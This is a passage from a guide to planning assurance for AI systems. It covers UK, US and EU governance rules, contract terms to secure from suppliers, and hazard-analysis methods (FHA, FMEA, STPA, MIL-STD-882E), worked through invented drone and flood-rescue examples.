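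Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance but that defence needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities to apply it. They studied requirements rather than a sample of projects, so they can show where staff lack a method but not how often projects fail for that reason. Their conclusion fits other evidence. The ministry acknowledged in its cover note to JSP 936 that many supporting tools were still in development. In January 2026, CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that UK defence lacked the in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure to assure AI at scale.

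### Civil systems

US federal agencies follow Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

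A robot that measures vital signs in a federal veterans' hospital would very likely count as high-impact. The drone would not come under the memorandum, which excludes AI in national security systems.

The EU's AI Act places a different duty on the provider, usually the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The provider follows this plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

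These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in those products. It also proposed replacing the compulsory template for the monitoring plan, which had been due by 2 February 2026, with guidance. Providers should therefore check the dates in the current legal text before setting their schedules.

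A hospital that buys the robot needs its own assurance plan as well as the provider's monitoring plan. The provider might monitor how accurately the robot measures pulses across all its customers, while the hospital also needs to know whether the robot arrives on time in its own two wards. The hospital and the provider depend on each other, because the hospital has the daily records and the provider can see faults that recur elsewhere.

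*Beyond accuracy* (2026) analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they leave the choice of measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The hospital therefore has to decide for itself that one late trip in 50 is tolerable, and record why.

### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's leaders wrote in their January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Kraus (2026) reported in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down.

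Invented figures for the drone illustrate a serious argument for this view. Suppose patrols currently report 40 of every 100 convoys to the commander, and 20 convoys pass each month. The drone would report 81 in 100, short of the 90 the team has promised. If the team holds it back for six months to reach 90, the commander loses about 49 reports. The improved drone would deliver fewer than two more reports a month than the current version, so it would need more than two years to make up the loss.

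However, the calculation depends on the figure of 81, which the team can trust only if someone has tested the drone in realistic conditions. If the classifier does so badly in snow that the drone reports only 30 convoys in 100, and the commander has sent the patrols elsewhere, early delivery makes things worse. The argument for fielding a flawed system sooner is therefore much weaker when nobody has measured its flaws.

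Congress's best argument for compulsory assessment is that offices under pressure to deliver are poor judges of how much testing they can skip. Another is that a flaw in a widely used model affects all its users at once. EconoTimes reported that four of the ten respondents to the GAO survey said no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible AI tenets. This is evidence of uneven practice, though not of harm. Congress also sought to limit delay. It gave the section 1533 team the purpose of enabling rapid development and procurement, and ordered procedures for reusing other agencies' assessments. Kraus suspects that the Pentagon may apply the framework with less emphasis on safety than the text suggests.

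Kapusta and colleagues argue that rigour need not cause delays. They attribute much of the slow adoption of AI in defence to uncertainty about testing, assurance, acquisition and requirements. For example, if the authorizing body asks for results in snow only after the drone team has finished its summer tests, the drone must wait until January for a winter trial. If the team had known about this requirement from the start, it could have planned the trial without losing half a year.

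Their explanation is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than measured delivery times. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers indirect support. It reports a trial of a prototype assurance process and suggests that, where resources are short, assurance might be most valuable early on. An early review can change a design or a contract while changes are still cheap.

To settle the dispute, the plan's writer has to decide which work must be done before first use. The team can start with tests that might show the drone is worse than the patrols, then field it within the limits those tests support, perhaps on clear roads only. Work on snow can continue after fielding, but without a date, a budget and an owner it is effectively cancelled.

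### What to secure before signature

Much of the plan depends on information that only the supplier has. In a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that British policy requires AI from outside suppliers to meet the same standards, with the same level of assurance, as AI developed within the ministry. But JSP 936 is addressed to the ministry. A supplier generally owes only what the contract and the law require, and the buyer has the most bargaining power before the contract is signed.

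| Secure | A possible term for the drone | What the buyer cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, dates, places and labelling methods, with the right to inspect samples | Find out whether the classifier has learned from any images of snow |
| Model details | Design, version, known weaknesses, the supplier's test results and any models from other companies | Decide which weaknesses to test first |
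| Test access | Independent testers may run their own images on the exact version that will fly, before acceptance and after each change | Check the supplier's figures |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' notice of any change to the model, its settings or its hardware, and six months' further use of the old version | Repeat tests before a new version enters service |
| Service logs | Images, scores, alert thresholds and model versions, in a readable format, kept for two years | Work out why a convoy went unreported |
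| Incident reports | Notice of serious faults within 48 hours, including faults that other customers find | Act on a fault before it affects the mission |

The contract should also give the buyer the right to keep the images its drones collect and to give them to another supplier for retraining. It should state whether the current supplier may train on those images, and forbid any training on the independent test dataset. For civil agencies, a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, bars suppliers from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

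A standard form can save some negotiation. CETaS (2024) proposed a "system card" for UK national security, where suppliers would document a system's legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical properties. It also recommended requiring suppliers by contract to share this information and investing more in staff who can review it. Britain's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for AI practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers that the handbook calls for evidence about the whole system as well as figures for the model.

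Officials at four US agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful terms on data rights or testing, because their policies did not require it. Each contracting officer may therefore have to learn the same lessons again. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act should help with security, since it directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI.

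### When the supplier hosts the model and refuses

Some suppliers will not accept these terms, especially if they run one model for thousands of customers. Suppose the drone sends its images to a classifier on the supplier's servers, and the supplier refuses to reveal its training data, give notice of changes or hand over logs. The buyer can make up for some of these refusals better than others.

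Logs are the easiest to replace. The buyer can route all traffic through its own software, which records each image, answer and time. These records are enough to reconstruct what the operator saw, but not what happened inside the model.

The buyer can detect some unannounced changes by sending the classifier the same 500 truck images every week. If it flagged 475 of them at acceptance but flags only 450 a month later, something has probably changed, and the owner can suspend use until the testers have investigated. This method detects changes only after they have happened, and it can miss those that affect only conditions absent from the images. The supplier could learn to recognise these images, so the buyer should keep them separate from the independent test dataset.

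Secrecy about training data is harder to overcome. Testers can use images taken after the supplier finished training the model, which the model cannot have memorised. These images test the model fairly on the conditions they show, but not on conditions the testers didn't think to include. Knowing what the training data contained would help the testers decide which conditions to include.

A supplier that refuses to show its secrets to a customer may agree to show them to an independent assessor. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) raises the possibility of a modular assurance case with a hidden inner part. For example, the supplier of a drone's classifier would argue in a confidential module that the classifier meets a stated claim, and the buyer would use that claim in its own case for the whole drone. The buyer can be confident in the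 claim only if the assessor is competent, independent of the supplier and free to report that the claim fails.

The supplier may also restrict what customers do with the model, or withdraw it. In February 2026 the US military faced losing access to an Anthropic model that it used across its operations. According to techUK's opinion article *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, the military had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the model. Anthropic considered current systems too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. In its January strategy, the Pentagon calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Whatever its view of such limits, a buyer should agree on permitted uses before signing and keep a tested fallback, such as the patrols or a second model on its own computers.

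If important gaps remain, the buyer can narrow the operating limits. For instance, the commander might use the hosted classifier to suggest roads for patrols to visit, but never treat a lack of detections as evidence that a road is empty. If the mission depends on that evidence, and the supplier will not let the buyer test the version in use or control changes to it, the buyer should choose another supplier.

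## Describing the mission and finding the risks

Once the plan has an owner and the supplier has agreed to share what the testers need, the team can begin the technical work. The team first describes what the system is for and where people may use it, then looks for ways it could fail. The remaining steps use an invented example in which a flood rescue service flies drones over flooded streets, an AI component flags people in the footage, and a coordinator sends boats to pick them up.

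### The flood rescue system

| Part of the description | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find people stranded by floodwater and get a boat to them |
| Equipment | Four drones with ordinary daylight cameras, a radio link to the control room, six boats |
| AI component | A model in the control room that examines the footage and draws a box, called a flag, around anything it classifies as a person |
| People | Two drone pilots, the boat crews, and one coordinator who checks each flag and decides where the boats go |
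| Operating limits | Daylight; altitude of 40 to 80 metres; visibility above 1 kilometre |
| Excluded uses | Declaring an area empty; identifying individuals |
| Requirement | Within the operating limits, the AI component misses at most 5% of the people visible in the footage |

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes a realistic river rescue in which a drone's vision model detects a victim, a human commander confirms the image, and responders go out by boat.

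Each operating limit needs a reason and a way to check it. The cameras cannot detect body heat, so the pilots land by sunset. Before each flight, a pilot checks visibility by looking for a landmark a kilometre away. The altitude limits depend on the camera. Suppose its image is 3,840 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 1.5 times as wide as the drone is high. At 80 metres, the image has 32 pixels for each metre of ground, so a head 22 centimetres wide spans about seven pixels. At 40 metres it spans about 14, and at 120 metres fewer than five. Flying below 40 metres would give a sharper picture, but the drones would need more passes to cover the same streets and would come closer to power lines.

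Suppliers may not have the figures to support such limits. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) notes that existing models for detecting people often lack performance figures across a wide range of flight heights. To fill the gap, the researchers trained an existing model further on footage from their first flights.

The requirement also has to define "visible" and "miss". A person is visible if two trained reviewers, who can pause and replay the recording, agree that someone is there. The AI component misses that person if it never raises a flag while they are in view.

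Even with these definitions, the requirement doesn't cover the whole mission. Suppose a flood strands 100 people, and 40 of them are indoors or under trees. The AI component can just meet the requirement by flagging 57 of the 60 visible people, even though the drones have missed 43 of the people who need help. A component that also flagged every floating log would still meet the requirement, but it would overwhelm the coordinator with false alarms. The team can keep the requirement, but it should record both problems as hazards.

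### Interviewing people who know the mission

MITRE's method for finding risks starts with an interview. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) provides a script for questioning whoever brought the concern to MITRE's laboratory. For the flood service, this might be the head of operations. The interviewers email some questions and collect documents beforehand. They spread the protocol's four phases over at least two sessions, preferably three, so that they have time to study the answers.

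In the *understand* phase, the interviewers ask what problem the system addresses, how it works, how far along development is and what should happen if everything goes right. The head of operations would choose "emergency management" from a list of sectors and "computer vision" from a list of applications, then describe the workflow in three to six steps. The interviewers also ask where people take part in that workflow. They repeat the main answers so that the interviewee can correct them, then write them up as a use case description.

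In the *identify* phase, the interviewers ask which assurance needs worry the interviewee most, and why. An assurance need is a quality that the system should have, such as accuracy or resilience. The interviewers sort the reasons into seven kinds, including direct observation, lessons from an incident, policy and tradition. The kind of reason later helps show how much weight a worry deserves. For example, a worry about glare deserves more weight if a pilot has seen the system fail in glare than if glare is listed only by tradition. The interviewers also ask about concerns the team has already resolved and problems that might arise as more people use the system. The phase produces a list of needs with a reason for each.

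In the *discover* phase, the interviewers help the interviewee find needs they haven't thought of. They present a chart of 66 specific needs in 11 categories, such as "secure", "interpretable" and "human-empowered". Ward, Stanley and colleagues compiled the chart from about 50 frameworks and reports available by mid-2023 (*The AI Assurance Landscape*, 2024). The interviewee finds their own concerns on the chart and then considers the remaining needs, category by category. The interviewers also present up to three similar past cases. For the flood service, one might be a drone search for hikers. MITRE had planned an archive of cases but not yet built it when the protocol came out, so interviewers had to draw on their own experience. The phase produces a longer list of needs, worded in the chart's vocabulary.

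In the *prioritize* phase, the interviewee ranks about six needs, names the worst credible result of neglecting each, rates its severity and likelihood, and says how much risk would be acceptable. They do this for the system as it is, then reconsider their answers for the system in regular use. The interviewers write a priority report that makes recommendations and states each worst result as an if-then sentence. This turns a vague need such as "resilient" into a hazard that a tester can check, such as "if rain blurs the picture, then the AI component misses people on roofs."

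The protocol could miss hazards in two ways. Cutting the list to six needs makes the ratings manageable, but the flood service should keep a record of the needs it cuts. The interviewers also follow a script that has them ask the interviewee to imagine what end users might worry about, when they could ask the users themselves. The head of operations may mistakenly believe that the coordinator watches all the footage, so the service should interview the coordinator, a pilot and a boat crew separately, without their manager in the room.

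### Functional hazard analysis

Interviews bring out what people already know or suspect. Hazard analyses make them work through the whole system, including parts that worry nobody.

In a functional hazard analysis, analysts list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked badly or worked at the wrong time. The flood system has to record footage, transmit it, detect people, display flags and direct boats. One hazard is that detection stops while the video keeps running. The coordinator would then see video without flags, just as they would if the street were empty. An alarm that sounds after five seconds without processing would reveal the fault.

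*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) tested whether the method suits AI by applying it to a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one recipient. The paper found no gap in how the method identifies the functions that matter for safety. Giving a package to the wrong person does the same harm whether or not AI chose that person.

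In three columns added to the usual table, analysts record whether developers built the function from approximations or samples of data, whether it needs AI at all, and why it has to work without a check by a person or simpler technology. In the last column, the flood service would probably write that the coordinator checks every flag. That is true, but the check only guards against false alarms, because there is no flag to check when the AI component misses someone.

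Because analysts consider one function at a time, they can overlook a cause that disables several at once. Suppose the drones' footage and the boats' radios depend on the same mast. In the analysis, each serves as the other's backup. If the footage fails, boat crews report what they see by radio, and if the radios fail, the coordinator follows the boats on video. But when the flood cuts power to the mast, the footage and radios fail together, so neither can replace the other.

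### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. A team predicts how each could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The team then scores severity, likelihood and ease of detection and multiplies the scores to rank the failures. Part of the table for the flood system might look like this:

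| Part | Failure | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Rain or mud on the lens | The AI component misses blurred people | A pilot checks the picture every ten minutes |
| Radio link | Loses frames when traffic is heavy | People in view for only a few seconds never appear | Software counts missing frames |
| AI component | Misses people who are partly under water | No boat goes to them | Nobody notices during the flood |
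| Flag display | New flags cover older ones | The coordinator overlooks someone | The screen shows how many flags are still open |

The dirty lens is easy to find with FMEA, because anyone who considers the camera in a flood will think of rain. The entry for the AI component is less useful. A pilot can land the drone and wipe the lens, but cannot fix a model that misses people in water because its training images included too few of them.

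A hazard that involves no failed part is harder to find. Over several floods, the coordinator learns that the flags are usually right. With four video feeds to follow and the telephone ringing, the coordinator stops watching footage that has no flags. Suppose 200 people are visible in the footage and the AI component misses ten of them, as the requirement allows. A coordinator who watches all the footage might spot six of those ten, leaving four unseen. If the coordinator looks only at flags, all ten go unseen, even though every part still meets its specification.

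FMEA can catch this if the team analyses the work as well as the equipment. Radiotherapy teams map every step in the workflow and ask how each could go wrong, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. To catch the problem this way, the flood team would have to list "watch the footage without flags" as a step, but its description of the system mentions only that the coordinator checks flags.

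### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists software logic, bad timing, mistaken assumptions and poor coordination between people and automation among the causes of such accidents. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and ask who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.

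The analysis has four steps, which *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains and applies to three AI systems. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the flood service, one loss is a death, and one hazard is that no boat is on its way to a stranded person while the coordinator believes the street is empty.

They then draw a control diagram, which shows the coordinator directing the boats and receiving flags, video and radio reports in return. It also records what each controller believes about the situation, because people act on those beliefs.

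In the third step, analysts take each instruction and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe, which Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list. For the instruction to send a boat, these could be:

| How it could be unsafe | Flood example |
|---|---|
| The coordinator doesn't give it | No boat goes to a family on a roof |
| The coordinator gives it when it does harm | A boat goes to a floating log while someone else is waiting |
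| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The boat arrives after the water has covered the roof |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The coordinator recalls the boat while people are still in the building |

The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. The coordinator may assume that no flag means no person, and so send no boat to the family. The diagram helps explain why this belief would persist. The coordinator sees every false alarm but gets no information about people the AI component misses, and so learns about only one kind of error. Once the team has found this missing feedback, it can assign a second person to watch footage without flags. It can also show the coordinator occasional recorded clips in which reviewers found someone the AI component missed.

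Rismani and her co-authors found a similar problem in a tool that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. Nominally, the tool only supports decisions. But if a hospital requires doctors to use it, its alerts constrain what they do, so the analysts classified it as a controller. Likewise, the AI component controls the coordinator's attention if the coordinator looks only where it places flags.

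STPA analysts can miss hazards that arise during development, before the system is in use. In their survey of 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, Qi and colleagues found that most covered only the system in operation. Their summary table lists two that also covered development. All 31 treated the model as a single component, which hides any causes of hazards inside the model. *UniSTPA* (2025) makes the same two criticisms of safety analysis for self-driving cars.

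Suppose the supplier collected its training images at a summer exercise where volunteers stood in orange jackets. A control diagram that covers only the rescue leaves out how the images were collected, so nobody asks whether the model can detect people lying on a roof in dark clothes. The team can avoid this by extending the diagram to include data collection and training.

The method also takes time and expertise. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and notes that people mainly use it where lives are at stake. A smaller effort can still be useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google judged that catching the defects they found when these were first introduced would probably have prevented at least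 four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that a small team can begin with its worst possible losses and stop there if money runs out.

### Hazards that AI brings with it

All these analyses work better if someone involved knows how AI systems commonly go wrong. Training data is a good place to start. Nagy and colleagues suggest asking where the data came from, whether it is real or synthetic, how well it represents the conditions of use, and whether an independent party will review it. The flood team could count how many training images show children, people in water, people under blankets and people photographed from 80 metres, and treat a count of zero as a hazard even before anyone has tested the model.

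People often misuse a system with good intentions. A pilot will want to keep flying after dark if people are still missing. An official may ask whether a district is empty before engineers release water from a reservoir, and the coordinator may answer from the flags, even though the description excludes that use. In their three case studies, Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found hazards that arose when retraining, updates or wider use outpaced existing safeguards. The flood team can look for such hazards by asking what people will be tempted to do with the system once they trust it.

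The team should consider hostile inputs, even though few people have a motive to attack a flood rescue. Someone could put mannequins on a roof to draw boats away from a street they want to loot, or tamper with the model file before the supplier delivers it. The team should give the same attention to accidental corruption, such as video that breaks into blocks when the radio signal is weak. Nagy and colleagues have analysts ask whether corruption of each input would require further training, and whether the developers could find or create enough realistic examples.

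Hazards can also arise between two models that both work as intended. Search software can send drones where it estimates they are most likely to find someone, as the software in the wilderness experiment did. Suppose the flood service adds such a planner, and the planner lowers its estimate for every street where the AI component raises no flags. If the component misses a family, the planner will send fewer drones to their street, leaving fewer chances to correct the mistake. Testing either model alone would not reveal this hazard.

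The last source is failures and near misses elsewhere. The team can ask other rescue services, the supplier and its other customers about them, and search public incident databases. If a similar system failed for a reason that doesn't apply to the flood service, the team should write down why it doesn't.

### Comparisons of the methods

Few studies compare these methods on machine-learning systems. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, then analysed three stages of the product's life.

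| Stage | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because the same person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next, the lists were not meant to be exhaustive, and failures and unsafe control actions are different units.

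With each method, the researchers noticed that a filter meant to remove other languages might also remove new English words. Only STPA revealed that one team might give another its filtering requirements too late. The researchers also found that the product team adjusted the image model without seeing results from the filter that screened the model's output.

Qi and colleagues extended STPA to also cover development and the layers inside a model. They applied the extended version to automatic emergency braking and found more hazards than an earlier plain STPA analysis had, but their version took more time and was more complex. Because they were comparing their own method with an analysis by other researchers, some of the difference may be due to the analysts.

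The most careful experiment did not involve machine learning. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used three methods: STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from an accident to combinations of causes. The group applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance), so the experiment produced nine reports.

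| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety requirements reported | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all the real requirements that were found. But the three figures add up to one, so they only show how the requirements the students reported were divided among the methods. The figures would be the same even if the students had missed half of the real requirements with every method. STPA still produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute of work, though its per-minute lead over FMEA was only about 10%.

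There is little evidence for supporters' frequent claim that STPA covers all the causes that older methods find, and more. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons on autonomous ships that favoured STPA, and one on automatic braking that found advantages and disadvantages in all four methods tested.

Using at least two methods with different starting points is safer for the flood service. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA before FMEA, because the interactions between parts of a system are often harder to change than a single part. The service could therefore decide who watches which footage before it compares lens covers.

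### Why no list is provably complete

A team cannot calculate what share of the hazards it has found, because nobody has a complete list of them. In a test, by contrast, reviewers know how many people were there, so they can tell that the AI component missed 12 of 300. In their study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues had to check their findings against published concerns, and they acknowledged that full validation is hard when the analysis predicts failures that haven't happened.

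Analysts also work from a description, and they are likely to miss anything it leaves out. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* says that when analysts apply guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to diagrams of a system, incomplete diagrams may lead to an incomplete or misleading list of hazards. The same applies when analysts work from a table of functions, a list of parts or a control diagram.

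Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain.

This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. A hazard that one team overlooks is often hard for the other to see, especially if both work from the same description. A small overlap is therefore a clear reason to keep looking, but a large one doesn't show that the list is complete.

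### The hazard log and when to stop searching

No one can prove that the list of hazards is complete, so the plan should ensure that people keep a hazard log, with an entry for every hazard anyone has raised, and continue to add to it.

| No. | Hazard | Found through | Response and owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Detection stops while the video keeps running | Functional hazard analysis | Alarm after five seconds; supplier | Closed after the alarm worked in 20 trials |
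| 12 | Coordinator stops watching footage without flags | STPA | Second viewer; head of operations | Open, with no money yet for a second viewer |
| 19 | Few training images show people partly under water | Review of training data | Film volunteers in water; supplier | Open until testers have checked the retrained model |
| 23 | Someone uses mannequins to draw boats away | Discussion of hostile inputs | None; head of operations | Set aside as very unlikely; reopen if it happens anywhere |

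The team should never delete an entry. It should close an entry only after somebody has checked that the response works, and record its reasons for setting any others aside. If a newspaper later reports a hoax with mannequins, the team can find entry 23 and reconsider its reasoning. Recording how each hazard was found also shows which methods are contributing. If every entry came from FMEA, the team has probably spent little time on how people use the system.

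The plan also needs a rule for when to stop searching for risks, or the search will end when people get tired or the money runs out. Ward and colleagues at MITRE used such a rule for their chart of assurance needs. They drafted the chart from the most comprehensive frameworks, then checked it against other frameworks chosen at random until they no longer had to revise it.

The flood service could adapt that rule. The team first has to cover every function, part and instruction, and every AI-specific source of hazards. It may then stop when two sessions in a row produce no hazard that needs a new response or test. Each of those sessions should use a different method and include at least two people who are new to the search, because a tired group rereading its own table will also find nothing new. If a deadline ends the search early, the team should log what it didn't examine so that whoever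 approves the system knows.

The plan should set dates for further rounds of the search for risks, for example after the first full exercise, after each flood and before each flood season, with some new participants each time. At the first exercise, a boat crew might report that volunteers on a roof climbed down into the water when a drone hovered nearby, because they thought it had come to lead them out. The team would add this report as entry 31, because it had considered many ways the AI component could miss people, but not what people would do when they saw the drone.

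## Rating the risks and deciding how much work each needs

The flood service now has a log of hazards, but not enough money to give them all the same attention. It can rate them using MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. Under this standard, engineers rate the severity and probability of each possible mishap. If software is involved, they also work out how much safety depends on the software, which determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it.

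### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap falls into a category if it results in any one of the outcomes listed in that category's row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
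| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

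Probability has six levels. The standard defines them in words, and an appendix adds figures as an example.

| Probability | Over the life of one item | Example figures |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | From 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | From 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | From 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
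| E Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen | Under 1 in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can move a hazard there. For the other levels, a matrix gives the risk:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
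| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard coded 1C, for example, is rated catastrophic in severity and occasional in probability, so its risk is high. A programme may use its own definitions or matrix only with formal approval.

In the flood example, a person whom the AI component misses can drown, so the severity is catastrophic. The probability is harder to settle. Suppose, as before, that the AI component misses ten of the 200 people visible in the footage, and that one in 25 people whom nobody spots dies before help comes. If the coordinator looks only at flags, the expected number of deaths is 10 / 25 = 0.4 per flood, or 0.002 per visible person. If the coordinator watches all the footage and spots six of the ten, four remain unseen,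 and the figures fall to 0.16 and 0.0008.

| | Rated per visible person | Rated per flood |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator looks only at flags | Occasional, so High | Frequent, so High |
| Coordinator watches all footage | Remote, so Serious | Frequent, so High |

The deaths are the same in both columns, but the extra watching improves only the rating per person. The department lets programmes count mishaps per flight hour, per missile fired, per year of service or in other ways, as long as they document the numerical definitions they use. A team that wants a lower rating can often get one by choosing a smaller unit. The flood service should therefore settle on its unit before it calculates anything. "Per flood" is easier for a head of operations to picture.

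### Measures, in order of preference

Once a hazard has a rating, the team looks for ways to lower it. The department lists five kinds of measure, from most to least effective, and expects engineers to move down the list only when the better kinds are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For a person whom the AI component misses, the options might be:

| Kind of measure | Flood example |
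|---|---|
| Choose a design that removes the hazard | Boats search every flooded street, so no rescue depends on a flag |
| Change the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely | The supplier retrains the model on images of people partly under water |
| Add an engineered feature or device that interrupts the mishap | Software automatically sends a drone back over every street without flags |
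| Add a warning device | An alarm sounds when the picture is too blurred for the model |
| Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | A written rule tells the coordinator to watch footage without flags |

With six boats, the service can search every street only in a small flood. In larger floods it currently relies on the coordinator's attention, which counts as a procedure. The department advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The second viewer proposed in the hazard log would help but is also a procedure, so the service should combine it with something like the automatic repeat flight.

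Retraining ranks high on the list because it changes the design. But it can also cause new mistakes, so the team should not lower the risk's rating until testers have checked the new version.

### Why software gets a second rating

A manufacturer can run a thousand identical pumps for a year and count how many fail. Software seldom has such a record, because developers usually write it for one application, and its faults appear whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. The department therefore requires engineers to consider how much control the software has, as well as the severity and probability of failure, when they rate it.

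This reasoning only partly applies to a trained model. Testers can measure how often the AI component misses people, much as they would count failed pumps. But a miss rate from summer exercises may be a weak guide to performance in a winter flood, when people wear dark coats and the light is poor. The degree of control is useful because a team can establish it without knowing the miss rate.

The standard has five software control categories:

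| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous equipment, with no possibility for anyone or anything else to detect a fault and step in safely |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately, so that an error can allow a mishap |
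| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions; several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4 Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides information that matters for safety |

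Engineers combine the category with severity to find the software criticality index, from 1 (most critical) to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum amount of analysis and testing:

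| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None | None |

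An index of 1 means that the design needs the most scrutiny, not that it is unacceptable. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' software safety authorities, gives more detail on the tasks.

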